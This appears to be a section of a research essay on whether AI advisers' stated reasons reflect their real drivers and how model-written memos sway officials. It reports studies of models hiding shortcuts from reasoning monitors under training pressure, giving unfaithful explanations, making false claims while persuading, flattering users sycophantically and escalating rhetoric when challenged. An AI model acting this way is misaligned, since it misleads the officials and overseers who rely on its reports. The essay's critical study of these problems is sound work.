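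Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results showing that language about shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61% during training, while features of the solutions associated with shortcuts rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the solution features track real shortcuts, unmentioned ones became roughly four times as common. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed about level, which is good evidence that training pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

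This was one small run, and its shortcuts have nothing to do with foreign policy, but the mechanism should concern anyone who buys an AI adviser. A developer who penalises alarming passages in a model's reasoning may remove those passages without changing the model's behaviour. Memos are probably more susceptible to this than reasoning is, because human raters normally reward the text they can see.

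### Stated reasons do carry some information

Planted hints are a hostile test of whether a model will disclose something embarrassing, and stronger models may stop falling for them. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) instead ask whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next.

They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, short profiles from seven datasets. In one task the model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model then predicts the first model's answer for a similar patient who differs in at most two features. It makes this prediction once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues measure the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

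gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of wrong predictions that the explanations corrected. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, they correct 9 of every 30 wrong predictions, a gain of 30%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy.

Mayne and colleagues also found that a model's own explanations helped more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This counts against a common argument for dismissing stated reasons. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs, so their explanations are unlikely to be real introspection. If models had no such access, a stronger outside model should explain their answers at least as well.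 The result suggests that models have partial access.

Between 5% and 15% of the models' explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer about what the model would do. For GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the figure was 6% to 8%. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 could stay on course and let four men die, or swerve and kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it violated that principle by swerving into the men.

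It is unclear whether larger models will fix this. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to explain an answer by editing the input so that their own answer would change, then checked whether the answer changed. Each doubling in model size added 12 percentage points to the success rate. That can't continue for long, since about eight doublings would take the rate from zero to nearly 100%. Mayne and colleagues found a similar rise within one family of open models but no clear trend among proprietary models, the kind the Pentagon has been buying.

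Other experiments test whether a cited reason has any effect on the choice. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026), small open models chose between candidates with short profiles and said what a rejected rival's profile lacked, such as a date of death. Rastogi then added a sentence that supplied the missing fact and asked again. For three models choosing among four options, this moved the choice to the rival more often than an irrelevant sentence of the same length did (an odds ratio of 3.57). The effect was not statistically reliable with three other models or with six options. More consistently, an irrelevant sentence moved the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the rival that the model had named than to an option it had not mentioned. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the profile already contained the fact that the model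 said was missing.

Staff might confront the adviser after a mistake, hoping for a more honest account. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on guessing an author's age, then told them the truth and asked them to explain their reasoning. The models blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. The model that described its bias most fluently was also the most biased. Its explanation may have been correct, but its fluency was not evidence of better judgment.

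### What drives a recommendation to invade

None of these experiments involves the use of force. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) used a conjoint experiment to look for what drives a military decision. This survey method varies several features of a scenario independently to estimate the effect of each.

Chupilkin wrote five scenarios that resemble recent wars, including a preemptive attack, a humanitarian intervention and the invasion of a self-governing island. Each had seven features that could be high or low, which makes 128 combinations per scenario and 640 in all. Chupilkin ran each combination 100 times on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, for 64,000 answers. In the prompt, Chupilkin told the model that it was the country's leader and asked for a score from 0 (definitely don't invade) to 100 (definitely invade). The average score was 34.9.

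| Feature and change | Average effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Domestic support, from 25% to 65% | +25.6 |
| Probability of victory, from at most 30% to at least 70% | +22.9 |
| International condemnation, from limited to universal | −8.9 |
| Own military deaths, from at most 1,000 to at least 10,000 | −7.6 |
| Economic loss, from at most 2% to at least 5% of GDP | −6.5 |
| Civilian deaths, from at most 5,000 to at least 10,000 | −5.7 |
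| Window of opportunity, from stable to closing soon | +1.1 |

Chupilkin finds it concerning that civilian deaths counted least among the costs. That ranking depends partly on the ranges in the prompt, where civilian deaths might only double from the low level to the high one while military deaths rise at least tenfold. A high chance of victory added 31 points when the public supported the war and 15 when it didn't, so a faithful rationale would need to include this interaction.

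The results varied more across models than Chupilkin's description, "remarkably consistent", suggests. In a repeat of one scenario on four other models, international condemnation had the largest effect on GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3.0. Claude Sonnet 3.5 reacted most to a closing window of opportunity, which had no significant effect on GPT-4o mini in that scenario. Sonnet also became less willing to invade when victory was likely.

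The experiment did not compare the drivers with stated reasons, because GPT-4o mini was asked only for a number. It shows what moved the score, but not whether the model would have reported that public opinion moved it most. Adding "explain your answer" to the same prompts is the obvious next step, though *From Plausible to Actionable* warns that requesting an explanation can influence the decision itself. A researcher would therefore have to measure the drivers again under the new prompts before checking the explanations against them.

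### Can't the official just judge the argument?

A practical official may not care whether the stated reasons are the real ones, because a sound argument is sound whatever produced it, and human advisers also give reasons that aren't their real ones. If a memo shows that a helicopter can reach the stranded patrol boat before dark and a warship can't, it doesn't matter that the adviser picked the helicopter because it was listed first.

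The objection is right for that decision. It holds whenever the memo contains everything the choice depends on and the official has the ability and time to verify each claim. A fuel calculation or a treaty citation can meet this standard. Demanding faithfulness in such cases would only delay good advice.

Many crisis memos don't meet it, because an argument can be accurate and still leave out what matters. Suppose an adviser recommends a blockade mainly because polls favour one, and the memo lists five true facts about shipping and international law. The official can check all five and never get the chance to object that polls are a poor reason for a blockade. The missing material may also be the case for another option. If an adviser can write an equally strong memo for whichever option it happens to pick, the strength of the memo is no evidence that the option is right:

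odds after reading = odds before × (chance of so strong a memo if the option is right ÷ chance of so strong a memo if it is wrong)

When the two chances are equal, the odds stay the same, and only new facts that the official can trust should change them. The shifting recommendations in the nuclear benchmark make this a realistic worry.

In the ship incident, the argument for boarding was reasonable if the cargo was nuclear, so nobody could have found the error by examining the logic. An official with an hour and no access to the intercepts has to take most of the premises on trust. The argument's merits then depend on where its claims came from, which, according to the objection, the official should ignore.

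Officials also use an adviser's stated reasons to predict its later advice. Someone who reads that an adviser opposed an invasion because of civilian deaths will expect it to change its recommendation when the estimate falls. If the adviser behaves like GPT-4o mini, cutting projected deaths from over 10,000 to under 5,000 would raise its score by about 6 points, while a swing in the polls could raise it by 26. The official would be watching the wrong variable to predict the next recommendation, even if the argument in the original memo was sound.

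Mayne and colleagues' results are directly relevant, although their predictors were other models and the cases were patients and employees. Reading the explanations improved predictions on average, so an official who ignored every rationale would probably predict the adviser's behavior less well. But in about one case in fifteen, every predictor was wrong after reading the leading models' explanations, and a reader could not have told from the text of GPT-5.2's principle against active measures that the model would depart from it the next time.

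## How model-written arguments change people's decisions

A rationale can influence its reader whether or not it gives the real reasons for the recommendation. An AI adviser could sway an official through the recommendation alone, because someone facing a hard choice may welcome any guidance. It could also do so through the argument, which may contain facts the official lacked, or through conversation, where it can respond to every doubt. The source of the influence matters because deleting the rationale from a memo won't protect an official if the recommendation alone is enough to sway them, and a paper memo can't respond to doubts as an adviser in conversation can.

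Most participants in the relevant experiments were paid volunteers from online panels, who judged moral dilemmas, policy questions and quiz answers. The results therefore concern how text affects readers, but these readers were not officials.

### Advice without reasons

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, gave 1,269 people a version of the trolley dilemma in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path. Before judging whether pushing was right, each participant read a short piece of advice for or against it, with or without a supporting argument. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a "moral advisor". ChatGPT had written all of it in December 2022, and the researchers had deleted the argument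 from half of the versions.

| Advice | Judged pushing right when advised to push | Judged pushing right when advised not to | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| "Moral advisor", with argument | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| "Moral advisor", no argument | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

People's decisions depended heavily on the direction of the advice, but adding an argument had no detectable effect. The 70% and 77% in the first two rows do not differ significantly (p = 0.19), so it would be wrong to conclude that ChatGPT's argument weakened its advice. But with roughly 170 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about 9 points either way, so the argument is unlikely to have added more than two or three points.

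No group judged the dilemma without advice, so the gaps show how much judgments differed between people given opposite recommendations, not how far either recommendation moved people from their own view.

Krügel and colleagues suspect that people find dilemmas so unpleasant that they take any advice and find a justification afterwards. Consistent with this, participants who followed ChatGPT's advice rated it as more plausible if they had seen an argument (4.3 against 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 6), although the argument had not made people more likely to follow the advice. If an official says a memo's reasoning was convincing, that is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning changed the official's decision.

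The ChatGPT text was old and static, and people rarely face a dilemma like whether to push a stranger off a bridge. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used everyday dilemmas and had participants talk to a working model first. In one, the participant has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer who would pay $300. In the experiment that varied the reasons, which had 663 participants, the model always appeared to recommend the selfish option.

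When the model recommended an option but gave no reasons and only restated the situation, participants moved about 7 points toward that option on a 100-point scale. When it gave absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated, participants moved about 7 points away from it. The reported averages imply a shift of about 10 points toward the option with good reasons, which was not significantly more than with no reasons. Good reasons may have helped a little, but the recommendation itself accounted for most of the shift.

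Landes and colleagues conclude that people check advice for obvious defects and defer to it if they find none. Advice from a language model that writes like a capable staff officer will pass that check almost every time, even when the advice is wrong.

Distrusting the model did little to reduce its influence. In another of their experiments, some participants first watched the model give irrelevant advice on other questions. They rated it as much less trustworthy but followed its next recommendation about as much as the other participants did. Labelling a report as AI-written may not make an official more sceptical of it either. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes research by Tormala and Lu, who found that people were more receptive to opposing messages when told that these came from AI. They considered AI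 better informed and less intent on persuading them.

In both sets of dilemmas, the participants already had every relevant fact, so they could not learn anything new about the trolley from an argument. Much of the rationale in an intelligence memo, by contrast, consists of claims that are new to the reader.

### Facts, true and false

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, which included foreign policy and defence. The model tried to move each participant toward a position the researchers had set, and participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers measured the effect as the difference between this group's average final rating and that of a control group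 that nobody tried to persuade.

The researchers gave each model one of eight instructions. Some called for storytelling or appeals to moral values, and one called for as many facts and as much evidence as possible. The facts instruction worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

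A March 2025 version of GPT-4o was less accurate when instructed to use facts. It made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. The number of false claims per conversation therefore rose from about two to more than nine.

Fabricating information does not seem to make a model more persuasive. When researchers told a Llama model to fabricate information, its claims became slightly less accurate, but its effect on opinions did not increase. A model that has to produce 25 facts probably just runs short of accurate ones.

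Readers are poor at noticing false claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05). Across 13 experimental conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Thirteen averages are weak evidence for a general law, and the conditions also differed in other ways.

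Among newer models, the effect of an instruction to use facts varies. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same instruction to seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people. It made Claude and Grok slightly more persuasive and GPT much less persuasive. Relative to the control group, GPT-5 changed the position of about 20% of participants with a plain instruction and 11% with the instruction to use facts.

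Chen and colleagues also had a model rate the conversations for ten persuasion strategies. Citing sources and numbers did not correlate with how much people were persuaded. Urging them to take a concrete step, such as signing a petition, had the strongest positive correlation, while admitting uncertainty and trade-offs had a negative one. These correlations may not be causal, since a model may well call for action because the user is already being persuaded. But if admitting uncertainty does make a model less persuasive, that is a problem for intelligence work, where a good assessment states how uncertain its conclusions are. A staff that kept whichever AI adviser wrote the most convincing memos would tend to reject advisers that admit uncertainty.

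Such selection is easy to do on purpose. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of 12 candidate replies would change the participant's mind most, and sent that one. This raised the effect of a small open Llama model from about 6 points to 9, matching a far larger version of GPT-4o.

### Good and bad advice in a paid quiz

Policy opinions can't be scored as right or wrong, so these experiments can't show whether people followed good arguments more readily than bad ones. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used a quiz instead. Participants answered ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned money for persuading them. On each question, the researchers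 randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Participants knew that the persuader's input "may or may not be helpful".

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 70.2% |
| Human argues for the right answer | 78.0% |
| Claude argues for the right answer | 82.4% |
| Human argues for the wrong answer | 62.4% |
| Claude argues for the wrong answer | 55.1% |

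Claude influenced participants more than the paid humans did, both toward right answers and toward wrong ones. People working alone got about 30% of the answers wrong, and Claude's honest arguments corrected roughly two-fifths of those errors. Its misleading arguments reversed roughly a fifth of the answers that would have been right. Participants could sometimes tell honest arguments from misleading ones, but not nearly well enough to rely on Claude appropriately.

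The figures also give a rough idea of how good an adviser has to be before it helps. If *p* is the share of questions on which Claude argues for the right answer, then

expected accuracy = 82.4% × *p* + 55.1% × (1 − *p*)

If the adviser is right 50% of the time, people score 68.8%, slightly worse than they would alone. The adviser starts to help when it is right about 55% of the time. If it is right 80% of the time, people score 77%, better than they would alone but worse than if they had followed every recommendation. The calculation assumes that people react the same way however often the adviser is right, which is doubtful.

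On the first question, participants followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed human persuaders, and that gap shrank by about a point with each further question. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After participants had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer that Claude argued against, they followed Claude 61% of the time, down from 73%. A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 found a similar decline.

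This is more encouraging than the experiment in which a poor record made no difference. In the quiz, people caught the model misleading them on the same kind of task, with their own money at stake. They could do so only because they knew the answer. An official reading about a ship's cargo usually doesn't know the answer, and may see too few crises to learn from the adviser's mistakes.

Liu and colleagues attribute part of Claude's success to words of extreme conviction, such as "completely" and "totally", which it used at a higher rate than the humans did. Hedging had no detectable effect on whether people followed Claude. In the 2026 comparison with expert humans, the models persuaded more people despite using fewer words of extreme conviction, which does not support the explanation based on conviction.

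### When the reader can answer back

An analyst can question a chatbot, but an official later in the process normally gets a page of text. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 41% further than a 200-word message it had written. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%. Those figures imply that the message alone moved people by about 7 points, so a short memo keeps roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

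*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. GPT-4 argued with about 3,700 Americans about immigration or school policy, and a six-turn conversation was not clearly more persuasive than one generic message. However, all of the effects were small, at 2.5 to 4 points, so a 41% advantage would be little more than a point, and the experiments could reliably detect only differences of 2 points or more. The two results are therefore compatible, and both indicate that text can persuade without a conversation.

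In conversation, a model can say a lot very quickly. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had researched the issues and could earn cash bonuses, but the models moved opinions 4.6 points further. The models averaged 294 words per reply and began answering in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The researchers then coached the debaters against the AI and limited the AI to human speed and message length. Under those conditions, the debaters and the AI were equally persuasive.

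So the models were not better than people at arguing, sentence for sentence. Much of their advantage may disappear in written reports, where a human analyst can also write a full page before anyone reads it. It may remain when one analyst with a chatbot produces ten pages in the time a colleague needs for one.

Staff are expected to check an adviser's work, but none of these participants was trying to. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a study in which 72 employees of the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) did try. They used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified how GPT-4 responded when the consultants probed or disputed its suggestions.

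When consultants challenged its answer, GPT-4 generally argued harder. At first it added statistics that supported its original answer. If a consultant pressed on, it apologised, flattered the consultant and stressed how carefully it had worked, without changing its conclusion. After further challenges it used a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244. The 72 consultants may be those who tried to validate the output, which is how Walsh describes them.

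The study describes these conversations, but it can't establish that the challenges caused the escalation, because nobody randomly assigned consultants to push hard or gently. Some may have pushed harder because GPT-4 was already sticking to its answer. Longer disputes also leave room for more tactics, and giving a justification is a reasonable response when a consultant asks for one. Walsh gives no rate at which consultants accepted a wrong answer. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh that "The entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised", but that claim goes well beyond this evidence.

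GPT-4 is also several generations old, and not all newer models persist in defending their answers. Chen and colleagues found that models were less persuasive in conversations where they rebutted the user, so arguing harder may fail. In a donation experiment, ChatGPT-5.5 hardly ever challenged anyone. Neither study had professionals dispute an analysis as the consultants did, but they suggest that a current model may be as likely to give way too easily as to defend a wrong answer too long. The remedies Walsh passes on, such as asking for a neutral tone or adding a second model as a critic, address only the tendency to defend wrong answers.

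### An adviser with no instruction to persuade

The political models and the quiz persuaders were all instructed to persuade people, but a staff that asks an AI adviser for its view gives no such instruction. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to that situation in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* and found no change in what people did.

Participants entered a lottery for £97 in real money and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before the final decision, some discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some didn't discuss it at all. The study had 572 participants, including the human advisers, and about 420 of them made a donation decision.

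Participants rated the model's advice as more convincing than human advice by about nine-tenths of a standard deviation, a large difference, and as more rational and trustworthy by similar margins. The model wrote 525 words per conversation, while human advisers wrote about 65. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of the differences in donations was statistically significant.

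That is weak to moderate evidence that the advice had no effect. The comparison between the model and no advice is the least certain, since the data are compatible with anything from about £10 less to £1 more. Still, ratings of how convincing an adviser is are evidently a poor guide to whether it changes decisions. Whether officers praised or dismissed an AI adviser's reasoning in a survey would not show whether it had influenced them.

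In the 2026 experiments on expert persuaders, by contrast, AI had a large effect on donations. Hackenburg and colleagues let participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence. The stakes were much lower than £97, which may explain some of the contrast. The difference in instructions is probably more important. Claude was told to raise money and given a strategy for doing so, while ChatGPT-5.5 was told only to stay on topic.

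The same model can therefore produce mild advice or strong advocacy, depending on one line in a prompt that the final reader never sees. An analyst who asks "what is this cargo?" gets mild advice, while one who has already decided that the ship should be boarded and asks for a memo arguing for it gets something closer to strong advocacy.

### From £97 to £37

When Maier and colleagues put the donation decision from the lottery study directly to the model, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, whether they prompted it as a participant or as an adviser. In conversation with real people, however, it suggested an average of £36.70, compared with £35.90 for human advisers.

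Maier and colleagues think the model accommodated the person it was talking to. When someone explains that they are short of money or had planned to give a third, the model proposes a sum that suits them. Human advisers propose similar sums because they come from the same population as the people they advise and have similar views about charity.

The £36.70 average covers only the 64% of conversations in which the model named a sum. Those sums averaged about £11 more than the final donations, which suggests that the model did not merely echo people. The researchers' explanation, accommodation, is the most likely one, but the study does not prove it. They did not run a counterfactual test by changing what a given user had said and rerunning the conversation.

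If it is right, testing AI advisers on fixed prompts can give misleading results. A tester who asked ChatGPT-5.5 about the lottery 20 times would have called it perfectly consistent and extremely generous, but would have been wrong about the advice users got. The benchmarks that ask models for a recommendation in a nuclear crisis use the same method, so a model that recommends restraint in every run could still endorse a strike when it talks to a commander who favours one.

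### Reasons for what the official already wants

Using a method from earlier research on sycophancy, Maier and colleagues found that the model explicitly or implicitly affirmed what the user was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. The model never openly challenged anyone, and human advisers did so in only 3% of conversations. Some of this affirmation is harmless, since people can split their own lottery prize as they like and a polite adviser has little reason to object. The rate could be lower on a question of fact, such as what a ship is carrying.

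In a crisis, a sycophantic adviser does harm by failing to correct the decision-maker's mistakes. If the duty officer in the patrol-boat example says that warships seem the obvious response, the adviser agrees and writes a page about the rival destroyer and the need to show resolve.

The officer had chosen warships before asking, so an experiment that compared decisions with and without the adviser would find no effect. The same could be true of the donations, since the amount people intended to give before talking to an adviser accounted for about 69% of the variation in what they finally gave. An adviser that mostly agrees with people will leave the average unchanged, but that does not excuse it if its purpose is to catch mistakes.

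The officer also gets what looks like a second opinion. How much weight it deserves depends on how often the adviser endorses bad plans. Suppose it endorses 95% of good plans and 79% of bad ones, an average of 87% if half of all plans are good. An officer who was 50% sure of a plan should then be about 55% sure after the endorsement. A page of well-ordered reasons will probably raise the officer's confidence much more than that.

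People don't seem to recognize this as manipulation. In the lottery study, the more an adviser seemed to agree with participants, the less manipulative they judged it to be, whether it was human or AI. Officials who rely on instinct to tell when an adviser is manipulating them will be least alert when it supports their own mistake.

A model can flatter users while refusing to change its answer. According to Walsh, GPT-4 told the consultants that they were correct and called the work a joint effort, but kept its original answer. An AI adviser could similarly flatter an official's judgment while pushing its own recommendation.

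### From survey participants to officials

Of these findings, the effect of a bare recommendation is the most likely to apply to officials, because it appeared with two kinds of dilemma and because crisis decisions often resemble dilemmas, with a bad outcome on either side. The exact size of the political effects is the least likely to apply. A shift of 8 or 10 points on a scale of agreement changes a decision only if the official was already close to changing sides. Many people did change sides in the 2026 experiments, however. Of those who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

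**Expertise.** Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among better informed participants (5.4 points) than among less informed ones (7.0 points). This compares AI with humans, so it does not show how hard experts are to persuade in general. The quiz suggests that specific knowledge protects people, since participants could resist a wrong argument when they were sure of the answer. A specialist in Chinese shipping might spot a bad claim about a manifest that a much more senior official would miss. The study of consultants shows that expertise also prompts people to question an adviser, but not whether their questions led to better decisions.

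**Accountability.** Claude succeeded in misleading quiz participants even though they lost money when it did. Those sums were tiny compared with the consequences of starting a war, and an official who will have to answer for a decision has a strong reason to check the advice. But that official also has a reason to want a document that justifies the decision afterwards, and an AI adviser can write one for any option. If Krügel and colleagues are right that people take advice to escape the burden of a dilemma, a heavier burden could make officials more willing to take it.

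The political conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants had nothing else to do. An official in a hurry may read only the first line of a memo. In that case the density of facts further down hardly matters, and the experiments on bare recommendations are the better guide. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring for elections, but the effect has no time to fade when an official is deciding on a boarding operation planned for the same night.

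**Group decisions.** Every participant in these experiments decided alone, whereas officials usually have colleagues who can object. How much that helps probably depends on where the colleagues got their information. If they have all read the same AI-written memo, their agreement adds little assurance that the memo is right. If each has consulted a sycophantic adviser in private, they may arrive with different opinions and a polished argument for their own, and find it harder to change their minds. Rank can also discourage objections, because a junior officer who doubts the memo has to contradict both the AI and the superior who endorsed it. Experiments with soldiers and officers come closer to these conditions than a survey panel can.

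## How soldiers and officers respond to AI recommendations

Whether an officer relies on a machine too much or too little depends on what the officer would have decided without it. In most experiments, participants therefore make a first judgment, receive a recommendation, and then keep or change their judgment. When the researchers know the right answer, they can sort each response into one of four categories.

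| | Participant follows the advice | Participant rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| Advice is wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

Turning these cells into rates takes some care. When there are only two possible answers, wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right, and right advice can help only someone whose first answer was wrong. The informative rates are therefore:

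automation bias = (right answers abandoned for wrong advice) ÷ (right answers that wrong advice contradicted)

algorithm aversion = (wrong answers kept despite right advice) ÷ (wrong answers that right advice contradicted)

Cases where the advice agrees with the participant's first answer belong in neither rate, because the participant will nearly always keep that answer and nobody can tell whether the advice influenced the decision.

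The advice in these experiments is usually a single sentence without reasons, so the experiments mostly test how people respond to recommendations rather than to rationales.

### Friend or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave an aircraft identification test to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) describes the procedure. Participants decide whether an aircraft belongs to their own military or an adversary's from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They do five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten rounds in which they have 7 or 10 seconds per aircraft and parts of the aircraft are obscured.

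In most rounds, after giving a first answer, participants see a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. A note describes the source as extensively tested or as still in testing. The recommendation is randomly right or wrong.

People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to the algorithm's advice. People with a little more background leaned toward automation bias, and this bias levelled off among people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

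If the curve is right, a short introduction to chatbots could make a staff rely on them more than it should, which matters for the Pentagon's GenAI.mil rollout. But nobody assigned participants their level of experience, so people at different points on the curve may differ in other ways too. Few participants were at the top of the scale, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

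### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis covers the AI's advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could check it against the picture.

| | Young adults | West Point cadets |
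|---|---|---|
| Trials in the analysis | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of wrong-advice trials (model estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The 3.9% understates how often wrong advice misled the cadets, because it is a share of all trials, including the roughly half in which the advice was right. The last row excludes those trials and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI. By that measure, wrong advice misled cadets about one time in twelve, even though they could see the aircraft. They still did much better than the young adults.

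The aversion figures look like an artefact of the coding. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. When a question has two possible answers, random advice does that about half the time, however skilled the participant is. The cadets went through about 520 easy trials with AI advice, so about 260 should have qualified, but the analysis includes 516. Likewise, the young adults went through roughly 1,580 such trials, and the analysis includes 1,592. The analysis therefore apparently also includes trials where the advice agreed with the first answer. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, heard the AI confirm it and kept the answer would count as averse to algorithms.

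The advice was right in about 258 of the cadets' trials, and in 229 of those, or 44% of all trials, they did not switch. That share falls sharply after a rough adjustment for first answers that were already right. Cadets were right 77% of the time in the practice rounds. If they did as well in the easy rounds, about 199 of the 258 first answers were right and 59 were wrong. Cadets accepted the correction in about 29 of those 59 cases and refused it in about 30, which is 6% of all trials. They probably did somewhat worse under time pressure, and at 65% accuracy the figure would be 12%.

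On these assumptions, cadets rejected correct advice in half to two-thirds of the cases where it could have helped, but gave up only about one in ten correct answers because of wrong advice. They seem to have kept their first answer too often.

I doubt that this has much to do with algorithms.

Cadets changed their answer after 6.5% of the AI's recommendations and 6.1% of the human analyst's. Young adults did so after 12.1% and 11.1%, respectively. The difference between the AI and the analyst was not statistically significant in either group. Kahn and colleagues' summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high, so the comparisons are more reliable than the absolute rates. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from participants' confidence in their first answer.

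Cadets did respond to how the note described the source. They switched after 8.5% of recommendations when the source was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, which Kahn and colleagues take as a sign of good calibration. This was sensible given what the cadets knew, but the advice was equally accurate under both descriptions. A vendor's assurance could likewise make a staff more willing to follow an AI adviser it has no means of testing.

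Kahn and colleagues cautiously attribute the cadets' greater resistance to wrong advice to their West Point training, which includes teaching about AI. Their model gives this little support, because background in AI did not predict who was misled, although a linear model could miss a curved relationship like the one Horowitz and Kahn found. The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets were volunteers from one course in one country, and 72% were men, compared with 43% of the young adults.

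Timing is a further problem, because the young adults took the survey in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and the cadets took it three years later. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person still knows little about AI. That resolves the concern about skill, but three years of watching chatbots make mistakes may have changed how readily people accept an AI's recommendation. Only a new survey of young adults could rule this out.

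### Israeli personnel and strike approvals

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, used a task much closer to real work. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting. They tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

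In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes a study in which participants decided whether to approve strikes. They were more willing to approve when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information eliminated this difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, but Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limits.

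This is good evidence that military personnel do not simply defer to machines. An AI label made people hesitate here, unlike in the persuasion research.

However, "aversion" has a looser meaning in this study than in the two-by-two table. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* explains that some researchers use the term only when people reject an algorithm that is recognisably the better option, while others apply it to any basic disapproval of algorithms. A lower approval rate fits the second meaning but not necessarily the first, since a person who rejects a bad strike because a machine proposed it has still made the right decision.

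The finding of no automation bias has a similar weakness. If officers approved 75% of the mistaken targets that human analysts proposed and 70% of those that the system proposed, the comparison would show aversion to the system, but officers would still approve most of its mistakes.

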